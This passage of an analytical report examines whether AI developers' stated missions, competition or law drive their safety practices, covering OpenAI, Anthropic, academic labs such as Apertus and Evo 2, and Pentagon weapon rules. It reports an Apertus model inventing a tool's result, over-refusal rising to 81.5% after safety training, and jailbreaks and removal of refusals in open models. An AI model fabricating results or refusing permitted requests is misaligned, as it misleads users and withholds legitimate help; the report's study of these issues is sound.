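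Of these changes, OpenAI's removal of open sharing from its mission best fits the idea that statements guide practice. OpenAI warned in its April 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. Ten months later it withheld the full version of GPT-2, again citing safety. But secrecy also suits a company that sells access to its models, as OpenAI began to do in 2020. And in August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two new models without restoring open sharing to its mission.

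The deletion of safety from the mission statement in the 2024 form is harder to interpret, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows when it happened. Altman signed the form on November 17, 2025, almost 23 months after the start of the year it describes. The new wording could reflect a decision made at any point in that period, or an edit by whoever prepared the form. OpenAI kept the older language further down, citing the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity" as the reason for a new safety committee.

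OpenAI's short mission statement isn't new. Its 2018 charter opens with almost the same words, then promises to try to build safe AGI. OpenAI, as quoted by Gioino, says it rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by "attempting to build safe AGI". On this account, safety moved from the goal to the method, and the goal of benefiting humanity never changed.

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, thinks it signals that profit now comes before safety. He also objects that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. When the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, they required directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profit, in decisions about safety and security. They also preserved the safety committee's power to halt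 a release. OpenAI's legal duties on safety therefore became more explicit the same autumn that its mission stopped mentioning safety. Ebrahim's objection still has some force, because a duty to consider only the mission protects safety less well if directors can read the mission as being about something else.

From 2016 to 2023, OpenAI's mission statement described it as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI repeated this in the form that Altman signed on November 13, 2024. About six weeks earlier, the company had announced $6.6 billion in new funding that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business. The form covers 2023, so the statement may have been accurate for that period, but by the time the form was public, OpenAI had a strong need to generate a financial return.

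### What OpenAI did while the wording changed

OpenAI's record doesn't fit the idea that its mission guided its safety practices. If the mission had guided them, OpenAI should have been most careful while the mission contained the word "safely" and less careful afterwards.

| Date | Change in practice | Apparent direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | System card for GPT-4; Superalignment team formed to work on controlling very capable AI; first safety framework | Stronger |
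| May 2024 | Superalignment team dissolved; board safety committee formed | Mixed |
| February–April 2025 | Late system card for deep research, none for GPT-4.1; less time for testers; looser safety framework | Weaker |
| November 2025 | Tax form without safety in the mission | No practice involved |
| First half of 2026 | Outside testing of GPT-5.5 ends only after broad internal use | Weaker |
| August–September 2026 | Astra delayed; tests required before broad internal use | Stronger |

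The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers of OpenAI's models now had days to examine a model, whereas one person who tested GPT-4 had been given six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, including by automating them. More efficient testing could still leave too little time, since automated tests mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of. The GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

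In the same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework. The new version allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. These conditions are meaningful, but the provision still made OpenAI's standard depend partly on what other companies do.

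Most of the decline came before Altman signed the form that left out safety, and some of the clearest improvements came afterward. A supporter of the mission theory could reply that leaders had changed their priorities by late 2024 and that the tax form recorded this a year late. That is possible, but an outsider who relied on the written mission would then have learned about the decline too late.

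Some of what the nonprofit parent did in 2024 also went against the new wording. Its grants rose from $2.6 million in 2023 to $7.6 million in 2024, and OpenAI listed alignment and safety research among their purposes for 2024 but not for 2023. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of building a model. The safety committee matters more, since the board formed it to oversee decisions on development and release. According to the tax form, OpenAI adopted the recommendations on governance, security and transparency that the committee made after 90 days.

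Anthropic, which kept its mission, offers a rough comparison with OpenAI. In the Future of Life Institute's index, both companies fell from a B to a C+ in risk assessment between December 2025 and July 2026. Their overall scores barely changed. Anthropic's fell by 0.01 points, from 2.67 to 2.66, and OpenAI's by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28. If dropping safety from its mission made OpenAI less careful, the effect was too small or too slow to show in these grades within about seven months.

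### What insiders and a lawsuit revealed

Public documents can't show whether leaders privately had other reasons for building AI. For OpenAI, departing staff and a lawsuit have supplied some evidence.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival, which may have influenced the criticism, but it's at least as likely that the disagreement caused the move. The complaint concerns the years when OpenAI's mission had its strongest wording on safety.

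Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now leads its competitor xAI, brought the lawsuit. According to Fortune (2026), the questions included whether Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had created a charitable trust through what they told Musk when they set up the organization, and whether they broke that trust when they restructured it. During the three-week trial, the lawyers showed emails, diary entries and text messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

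The entry in Brockman's journal that hurt OpenAI most was from November 2017. In it, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI couldn't credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation months later. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the entry in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial.

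OpenAI argued that Musk had also pushed for a for-profit company in 2017, on condition that he control it, and left when the others refused. Scripps News reports that the company also denied that anyone had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. In May 2026 the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise.

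The private journal was a better guide to OpenAI's legal form than the public mission. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and a benefit corporation in 2025, while its tax forms still described freedom from financial pressure. The journal entry is much weaker evidence about safety. It doesn't discuss how OpenAI should test or release its models, and a founder may want a for-profit company because it can raise more money for careful work. Musk's lawyers also chose their exhibits to win a case about money and control, so they had little reason to look for evidence about testing.

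### Anthropic weakens its promise to pause

Anthropic, by contrast, changed its best-known promise, while the purpose in its legal documents has hardly changed since the 2021 version that Willison quoted.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. The policy required stronger protections for models with more dangerous abilities. As PC Gamer quotes it, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic can't keep up with the safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

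| Subject | Before version 3 | Since version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If protections fall behind | Anthropic must pause, whatever rivals do | Anthropic may pause but generally doesn't have to |
| When it promises to delay | Whenever the required protections are missing | In limited cases that depend on rivals, such as when it is clearly ahead |
| Future protections | Requirements fixed to levels of ability | Public goals that Anthropic can revise |
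| Reports on overall risk | No regular series | Every three to six months |
| Outside review of those reports | Not applicable | Required for the most capable models if the public version omits important information |

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). First, it could not tell clearly whether models had crossed its thresholds. In biology, for instance, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended. Second, governments had acted slowly, and US politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest protection levels alone. Anthropic cited RAND's view that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

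Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the underlying problem as one of collective action. If a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This closely matches the race model, in which even a safety-minded team cuts precautions when a hostile rival is close behind.

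Only the third reason explains why Anthropic might be unable to keep its promise. The first two mostly explain why a pause would fail to persuade anyone else, and Anthropic says it applied the stricter protections when it was unsure about a threshold. The company also concedes that the situation it fears, in which it stops while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it required a sacrifice. This can be called honest, since withdrawing a promise in advance is better than breaking it under pressure, but a promise that lasts only until it might require a sacrifice gave outsiders little assurance.

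In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued within Anthropic for the changes, replies that the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that ambitious goals work better. Karnofsky joined after Anthropic had made the old commitments. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it shows that a company can keep its mission while the people who decide what it requires change.

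Anthropic had already loosened the policy before version 3, and its dated log of revisions records the changes (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it lengthened the time between evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. On May 14, 2025, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic disclosed both changes, and each had a plausible technical reason, but both made the policy easier to satisfy.

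Later revisions went in both directions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The trust and the board must also approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the world dangerous anyway. Anthropic can still rewrite the policy with the board's approval, and it published four revisions of version 3 in less than five months.

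Anthropic's practices did not weaken as soon as its promise did. Six weeks after version 3 took effect, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, although the policy didn't require that. A stable mission explains that decision better than a policy that had just become more permissive. But the decision only delayed a product and didn't halt training while rivals continued, so it doesn't show that the company would still make the larger sacrifice it once promised.

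Anthropic's remaining promise is to delay as needed to contain the risk if it develops a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. The first condition may already be met. The July policy defines such a model by the threshold for automated AI research, and in November the company said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. The second condition is much harder to meet because OpenAI and Google have models close to Anthropic's. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is clear. Without a large lead, it could keep this promise and never delay.

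### What Anthropic told investors

A share sale gives a company new owners who may care more about profit than about its mission. Anthropic's October filing shows how the company has tried to limit their influence and how much it has left to its founders.

*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trust directly elects three of the company's seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The seventh seat formally belongs to the trust's class of directors, but the trust can only nominate that director and can't appoint or remove them without a committee that the founders will probably control. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust can't make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

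Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of its scaling policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether anyone could make them miss a revenue target. To enforce the trust's terms, outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year, and few investors in a company this large will ever qualify. Sharma suggests that every board calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch.

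A crude estimate suggests that Anthropic could afford one 90-day delay. Mowshowitz puts its revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, an increase of about $5.2 billion. If the delay cost Anthropic one such increase, it would lose about 4% of the $131 billion it had on hand. A long pause would be harder to afford because the company has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

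*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so a purely commercial developer would have reason to include similar warnings.

The clearest commitments to something besides profit cost money. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and that the company will set aside at least 5% of its shares for public benefit. Being willing to give away money after earning it is different from being willing to give up revenue to test a model for longer. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because the company has a legal duty to balance profit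 with its public purpose. If they do, the mission will cost Anthropic money in a way it can't avoid by rewording a policy.

### Retreats at Google DeepMind and Meta

Axios reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found weaker or missing promises to pause at Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as at Anthropic and OpenAI, and described the changes as "moving the goalposts". In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed all four companies among those with conditions for halting both development and deployment. Meta had said it would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk.

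METR recorded only whether a policy contained such a condition, so a policy would still count even if its condition had been weakened, as OpenAI's framework did after its April 2025 revision. But the four companies have three different stated motives, and only one of them, OpenAI, is known to have cut safety from its mission, so a change of mission can't be the common cause of their retreats.

### Laws that ignore motive

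California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice put similar duties on companies regardless of their stated missions. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers with very large models and annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The EU code is a voluntary way to comply with a binding law. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

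| Company | Stated motive | First safety framework | EU code in summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety | September 2023 | Signed |
| OpenAI | Safety | December 2023 | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Scientific | May 2024 | Signed, by Google |
| Meta | Commercial | February 2025 | Refused |
| xAI | Scientific | February 2025, as a draft | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Mistral | Commercial | None published | Signed |
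| Alibaba | Commercial | None published | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | Scientific | None published | Did not sign |
| Z.ai | Commercial | None published | Did not sign |

The two companies with a safety motive published the first two frameworks, which would happen by chance one time in 36, and no law yet required them. Anthropic says it hoped to start a "race to the top", and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. These early frameworks may be the clearest effect of a safety motive in the record, but other companies copied the practice. By February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic's first policy, every American company in the table had at least a draft.

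Law played little part in the five frameworks, which all predate California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. A promise companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit was probably more important. METR counts 20 companies that had made that promise by December 2025, and 12 that had published a framework.

METR also checked those 12 frameworks for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection of weights and conditions for halting. Adding up its results shows that Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks had all nine, as did those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The other six had between four and eight. If two of the 12 companies were picked at random, there would be a 23% chance that both had all nine. On this measure, the gap between large developers with different motives had mostly closed before SB 53 took effect, although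 the count doesn't measure the quality of each element.

Whether a company signed the EU code doesn't closely match its motive for building AI or whether it has published a safety framework. Meta had published a detailed framework but refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law it was meant to explain. Mistral signed but has published no framework. The code asks companies to give their framework to EU officials but doesn't always require them to publish it, so Mistral may have an unpublished one. Mistral told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

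Comparing the institute's scores from before and after SB 53 took effect is a slightly better test. If the law narrowed the gap between companies with different motives, the scores of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI should have moved closer to those of the two safety companies. The three Chinese companies provide a comparison because California's law probably affects them much less.

| Group | Average score, December 2025 | Average score, July 2026 | Change |
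|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 2.49 | 2.47 | −0.02 |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | 1.45 | 1.33 | −0.12 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | 1.04 | 0.74 | −0.30 |

The gap between the American companies with a safety motive and those without one grew from 1.04 points to 1.14. Without xAI, whose score declined, the gap would have shrunk from 0.90 to 0.81. The other American companies' scores fell less than the Chinese companies' scores, as one would expect if the law held up weaker companies' scores. But the reviewers can change their standards between editions, and seven months is a short time for a law to work.

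SB 53 makes companies follow the frameworks they write but leaves most of the contents to them, which also limits what the law can achieve. It could encourage weaker promises, because a developer can now be fined for breaking a promise to pause, and promising less reduces that risk. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause 54 days after SB 53 took effect, but fear of fines was probably not the main reason, since Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with the law.

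### Whether mission, competition or law came first

Competition is the explanation that best fits the retreat from pause pledges. OpenAI made its safeguards depend partly on its rivals in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53 and seven months before Altman signed the tax form that left out safety. Anthropic made its promise to delay depend on its rivals in February 2026, although its mission had not changed. Both companies cited competitors in their new rules, and a company that wanted to look principled would be unlikely to give that explanation unless it were at least partly true.

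However, the effect of competition is hard to separate from that of capability. A promise to pause above a certain level of danger does not constrain a company while its models are far below that level, and by 2025 models were getting close. Companies might have weakened their promises at that point even without rivals. Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, which suggests that rivals also mattered. If capability alone had made the old promise too restrictive, Anthropic would have had no reason to keep that exception.

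The law seems to have influenced companies' safety documents more than their release decisions. Companies published system cards more punctually in 2026, after California made such reports compulsory. No new law required OpenAI to delay Astra in August or Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April, and neither company had just strengthened its mission. Each company had found that a model was more dangerous than its predecessors, and OpenAI had also just had a serious security incident.

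## University and nonprofit research labs

Universities and nonprofits also build AI models, but most of the evidence so far leaves them out. The Future of Life Institute grades only companies, and the 2025 transparency index excluded nonprofits. The 2020 survey did cover academic projects and found dedicated safety efforts slightly more often there than at companies.

University and nonprofit labs mostly build AI for scientific reasons, and they have no shareholders and few paying customers. They publish far more than companies do, but they rarely release in stages, and they differ widely in how they test. If commercial pressure stops companies from testing thoroughly and releasing gradually, these labs should do both better than companies do.

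### Five projects

The table lists the newest relevant release from each project. BLOOM is a historical entry because BigScience, the volunteer collaboration that built it, finished its work in 2022.

| Project | Stated reason | Safety tests | Access | Restricted or left out | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (2025) and Olmicro (2026), Allen Institute for AI | To give researchers models they can study and extend | Standard benchmarks for Olmo 3 | Everyone at once | Nothing notable | Weights, code and checkpoints; all training data for Olmo 3 |
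| Deep Ignorance models (2025), EleutherAI | To study safeguards for open models | Attempts to undo the safeguards | Everyone at once | Dangerous biology, left out of training data | Filtered models, and unfiltered ones for comparison |
| BLOOM (2022), BigScience | To open large language models to more people | A test of social bias | Everyone, under a license | 13 kinds of use | Weights, code, a card for each checkpoint |
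| Evo 2 (2025), Arc Institute | To model and design genomes | A check of its performance on human viruses | Everyone at once | Viruses that infect human cells, left out of training data | Weights, code, training data |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026), Swiss public institutions | To offer an alternative to a few large providers | Benchmarks and a manual review that can block release | Outside testers first, then everyone who accepts a policy | Criteria of the manual review | Weights, code, training data |

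Most of these labs' stated motives are easy to classify as scientific. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) says its mission is to build research artifacts that anyone can study and extend, along with AI tools for scientists. EleutherAI is harder to classify because it began as volunteers trying to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 but now focuses on understanding and aligning large models, which could reasonably count as a safety motive.

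Apertus is the hardest project to place in the four categories. Its home page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, advertises a model for "Sovereign AI". Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Apertus 1.5* that public institutions working in the open are the alternative to dependence on a few providers. Independence from foreign companies is close to a strategic aim of the state, although nobody on the project mentions defense. The team also wants to give researchers a scientific basis for work on open models, so "scientific" is probably still the best label, though a very uncertain one.

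### Disclosure beyond what companies publish

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have all let people download models while disclosing little about how they made them. Ai2 publishes nearly everything. For Olmo 3, it released every stage, checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and data point behind the models, plus the training code and logs (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). In its launch announcement, also titled *Olmo 3*, Ai2 promised that users could trace the models back to their training data.

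Ai2 has continued this practice with its latest language models. Its *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 30, 2026, describes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, which come with intermediate checkpoints, training code and evaluations. Ai2 kept them small so that researchers with modest computing power can study how language models learn.

Extensive disclosure can still be unclear in places. Apertus published the training data summary that the European Union asks developers of general-purpose models to provide, and AIAL, a research group in Ireland, graded it in August. *Apertus v1.5* (AIAL, 2026) gave the whole document high marks, including 100 for completeness and 82 for clarity, but gave its general information section only 48 for clarity.

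The safety results for Apertus also came late. CSCS (2026), the Swiss national supercomputing centre, announced version 1.5 on July 24, when people could already download the weights. The model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, named the safety benchmarks but left the scores to a technical report, due "in the coming weeks". That report appeared in October, more than two months after the weights, which was a longer delay than xAI's with the Grok 4 model card. Apertus is much less capable than Grok 4, so the delay mattered less, but anyone who downloaded it in August did not have the scores.

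Research labs would probably disclose more about their models than companies do, even if neither cared about safety. Academic careers depend on publications, and other researchers are more likely to use and cite a model if they can see how it was made. A company that published its training data would help its competitors and might be sued.

### Licenses and click-through agreements

None of the five projects kept a finished model from the public for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. BLOOM's developers instead tried to restrict what people could do with the model through its license. *BLOOM* (2022) explains the license as a balance between unrestricted access and responsible use. The license contains 13 restrictions on use, which the developers derived from BLOOM's model card and from an ethical charter that BigScience had written for itself. These restrictions cover only the trained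 model, and the source code has an ordinary open-source license.

A license like BigScience's can influence a hospital or a software company, which has lawyers and something to lose, but it does little to stop criminals, who will ignore it. BigScience also could not see how people used copies of the model on their own computers, and a collaboration of volunteers was unlikely to sue many of those who broke the terms.

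Apertus has weaker access controls. To download the model, people must share an email address and username and accept an acceptable-use policy. But its Apache 2.0 license lets anyone pass copies on, so the next user may never see the policy. Registration is more useful for telling known users about updates than for keeping anyone out.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA. It learned to predict the next letter in a genetic sequence, which lets it estimate the effects of mutations or propose new sequences. An earlier version, Evo 1.5, learned from about 300 billion letters of DNA, according to *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*. This DNA came from bacteria, archaea, the viruses that infect them, and plasmids (small loops of DNA that microbes exchange), and did not include human viruses. Evo 2 used about 9 trillion letters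 from all domains of life, so the Arc Institute, a nonprofit biology lab, had to decide whether to include viruses that infect people.

Evo 2's developers left human viruses out of its training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this made Evo 2 worse at modeling these viruses and at making predictions about them. The developers gave up something useful, since a model with those abilities could also help people who design vaccines.

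The exclusion seems to have worked better than Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro, perhaps because a viral genome is more specific information than hacking skill. But as with Kimi, anyone with the weights can train Evo 2 further on the missing data, and many viral genomes are in public databases.

Recent work with Evo shows how useful extra training can be. In August 2026, Kovac reported in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that scientists had used Evo 2 to design viruses that kill the bacterium *E. coli*, and that the designs did better in the laboratory than the scientists had expected. Such viruses might treat infections that resist antibiotics, though some scientists worried about misuse.

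The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, thinks the novelty is exaggerated but still wants researchers to stop. The post compares the work to training a language model further on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking for a poem about a man who kills an albatross. On this view, the model mostly repeated a virus it had been shown many times. That makes the result less impressive as invention, but it also suggests that a modest amount of extra data can teach the model one family of viruses very well, so the exclusion offers little reassurance.

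Testing Evo 2 as released would miss this danger. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that evaluators should allow for what a biological model could gain from additional data.

EleutherAI worked with UK AISI to study the same problem in ordinary language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering a model's original training data produces safeguards that resist tampering, unlike refusals, which people can train away. Filtering doesn't stop a user from pasting the filtered material into a prompt or giving the model a search tool. Even so, this is among the most relevant safety research for anyone who publishes weights, and it came from a nonprofit using donated computer chips.

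### How Apertus tests for weapons

Apertus is the main exception to the pattern of open release with light testing. Xu and colleagues argue that testing an open model's refusals isn't enough, because anyone can remove them after release. So the team also made and tested versions of each release candidate that no longer refuse. People then checked by hand how much the models could help with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons, cyberattacks, and the sexual abuse of children, among other harms. A single risk that was both likely and severe could block the release.

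Independent testers got early access to the models, including the versions without refusals. Separately, 15 organizations with about 50 engineers and other experts tried the models a month before release, mainly to see whether they worked in real products. This early access was a form of staged release, although everyone got the weights soon afterwards.

The team keeps the criteria for its manual review private because a list of what makes a model useful to terrorists would help them. It will provide the review report on request. This is reasonable, but the public has to trust the team about its most important test, as it does with many companies' tests.

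The smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct requests on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, but with 31.5% of those that used human-written tricks to get around its training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's limited capability is the main protection against misuse. METR reached much the same conclusion about Anthropic's far more capable models.

Safety training also raised the smaller Apertus model's refusals of supposedly harmless requests from 3.6% to 81.5% on one difficult test, though some of those requests were fair to refuse. A company with paying customers, such as OpenAI, might not have accepted such a large increase, because it has more to lose from annoying its users than the Apertus project does.

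### Is openness itself a safety practice?

Supporters of open models argue that openness makes them safer because outsiders can find problems without asking permission. Anyone can examine Olmo 3 without Ai2's approval, and Ai2 can't redact their findings. METR, by contrast, could review Anthropic's risks only with the company's permission and subject to its redactions.

Wiggers (2026) notes in *Introducing Olmicro* that researchers have relied on the checkpoints of Pythia, a set of models that EleutherAI released in 2023, to study how models memorize information and develop new abilities. Such work needs copies of a model saved at many points in training, which companies seldom publish.

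Researchers tried to detect when Apertus was making things up by training probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals. The same method worked on a Meta model but failed on Apertus, whose internal signals grew about a hundredfold toward its deeper layers. After the researchers corrected for this growth, the probe ranked a made-up statement above a true one about 90% of the time. The finding also gave the team a reason to reconsider part of its training method.

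Opponents reply that malicious users get the same access. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, reports that models like Apertus could help defenders respond to faster and more autonomous cyberattacks, but that criminals can exploit the same abilities. Xu and colleagues concede that people can remove the safety training from the model and misuse it at scale.

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of Apertus. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) put downloads at more than four million after the first year. The project advises users to download new weights every six months, partly to honor requests to delete personal data, but can't make them do so.

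I think the disagreement depends mostly on who wants the problem fixed. One of the organizations that tried Apertus before release found that the larger model could invent a software tool's result instead of waiting for the real one. The team corrected the fault, and users who rely on such results would want the correction. But if outsiders found that a model could help make a weapon, the people most interested in that ability would keep the old version. Openness therefore helps much more with failures that users want to avoid than with abilities that some users want to abuse.

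Openness also combines practices with different risks. Publishing test results, safety rules and a description of the training data gives outsiders much of what they need to criticize a developer, without giving attackers a model to run. Publishing the weights allows deeper research but can't be undone. The five projects do both, so counting their openness as a single safety practice would give them credit for releasing weights, which could be harmless for a small model but reckless for a very capable one.

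### Budgets, laws and ethics boards

Research labs may forgo staged release more because of money than motive. To give people access in stages, a developer normally has to keep the weights private, run the model on its own servers, filter requests and pay staff to watch for misuse. Publishing the weights lets other people pay to run the model. Few research projects could afford staged access for long. According to *Stronger Together* (2023), everyone who worked on BLOOM was either a volunteer or had an agreement with an employer. A grant from the supercomputing centre supported *Apertus* (2025), the first version of the Swiss model.

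Apertus 1.5 had a budget of about 9 million hours of computer chip time, worth about $27 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour, while Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power.

These models also fall below the size at which new laws require tests for catastrophic risks. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. These laws therefore don't explain why the Apertus team tested for weapons risks, so its testing is better evidence of its own concern than a similar test by a large company in 2026.

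University researchers often need approval from an ethics board, but these boards usually review risks to the people who take part in a study. A board would consider risks to the bilingual volunteers who rated Apertus's translations, for example, but not whether the finished model could help someone make a weapon. Under federal rules in the United States, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among the risks of research.

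Some universities have tried to fill this gap. Stanford created a separate panel that asks applicants for certain research grants to consider harms to society and plan how to reduce them. But the panel reviews proposals before the work starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Companies' safety frameworks have weaknesses, but they do require somebody to test the finished model.

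### Companies at the same technical level

It is fairer to compare Apertus with models of similar size that companies publish than with Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because the latter comparison would mostly measure differences in capability and money. Xu and colleagues ran several safety benchmarks on company models of similar size, all with the same methods.

| Model | Stated motive | HarmBench: harmful requests that succeed | BBQ: avoiding stereotypes | ToxiGen: handling hateful language | WMDP: knowledge relevant to weapons |
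|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Scientific | 26.5% | 67.6% | 81.8% | 53.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B (Ai2) | Scientific | 21.0% | 73.2% | 83.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (Alibaba) | Commercial | 1.6% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 45.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Scientific | 29.1% | 80.5% | 86.8% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Commercial | 39.2% | 72.0% | 87.3% | 57.1% |

Lower scores are better on HarmBench, and higher scores are better on BBQ and ToxiGen. A model with a higher WMDP score knows more about dangerous subjects, but the score partly reflects general knowledge.

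Among the smaller models, Alibaba's resists harmful requests far better than either model from a developer with a scientific motive. Among the larger models, Apertus does better than Meta's Llama 3.3, though Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and Apertus's developers could use newer methods. Five models from four developers are too few to support a general claim about motive, but their scores are evidence against the idea that a scientific motive or public funding reliably produces a model that is harder to misuse.

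The safety practices behind these models don't follow the same pattern as the scores. The Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba an F for risk assessment, while Apertus has a manual review for dangerous abilities. Alibaba is much richer and has much stronger models, so neither money nor capability can explain why the Swiss project appears to have tested more. Alibaba may have tests it hasn't published, and Apertus hasn't published the details of its review either.

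University and nonprofit labs still disclose more than commercial developers of open models, which is the fairer comparison. Ai2 and Apertus publish their training data, while Alibaba and Meta don't. The two groups differ much less in how gradually they release their models. Moonshot, a commercial company, published the weights of the far more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro almost as quickly. Among developers of open models, quick release to everyone seems to come with the decision to publish weights, whatever the reason for building the model.

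No university or nonprofit has a model at the frontier. The nearest precedent is OpenAI in February 2019, when it was still a nonprofit and chose to release GPT-2 in stages.

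## Government and military programs

Governments don't appear to have built any of the leading AI models, but they buy them for their armed forces, and a few test them. These activities leave different records. A government that builds AI can keep all of it secret, one that buys AI depends on a supplier with its own rules, and one that only tests other people's models has no product to protect.

One would expect a national-security motive to produce formal testing rules and strong secrecy. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is a good test case because it publishes its main rules and has several auditors.

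DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds AI and sometimes publishes a fair amount about its work. In April 2024 it announced that AI had flown a modified F-16 fighter in practice dogfights against a human pilot. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. It tested defensive maneuvers before offensive ones, and pilots on board could switch the AI off. The team tested in careful stages, but DARPA chose which program to publicize, and anyone testing a fighter with people inside has ordinary reasons to be careful.

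The Pentagon mainly buys its general-purpose models. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and allowed them to develop their own where a commercial product wouldn't be suitable.

### Two approvals for an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it.

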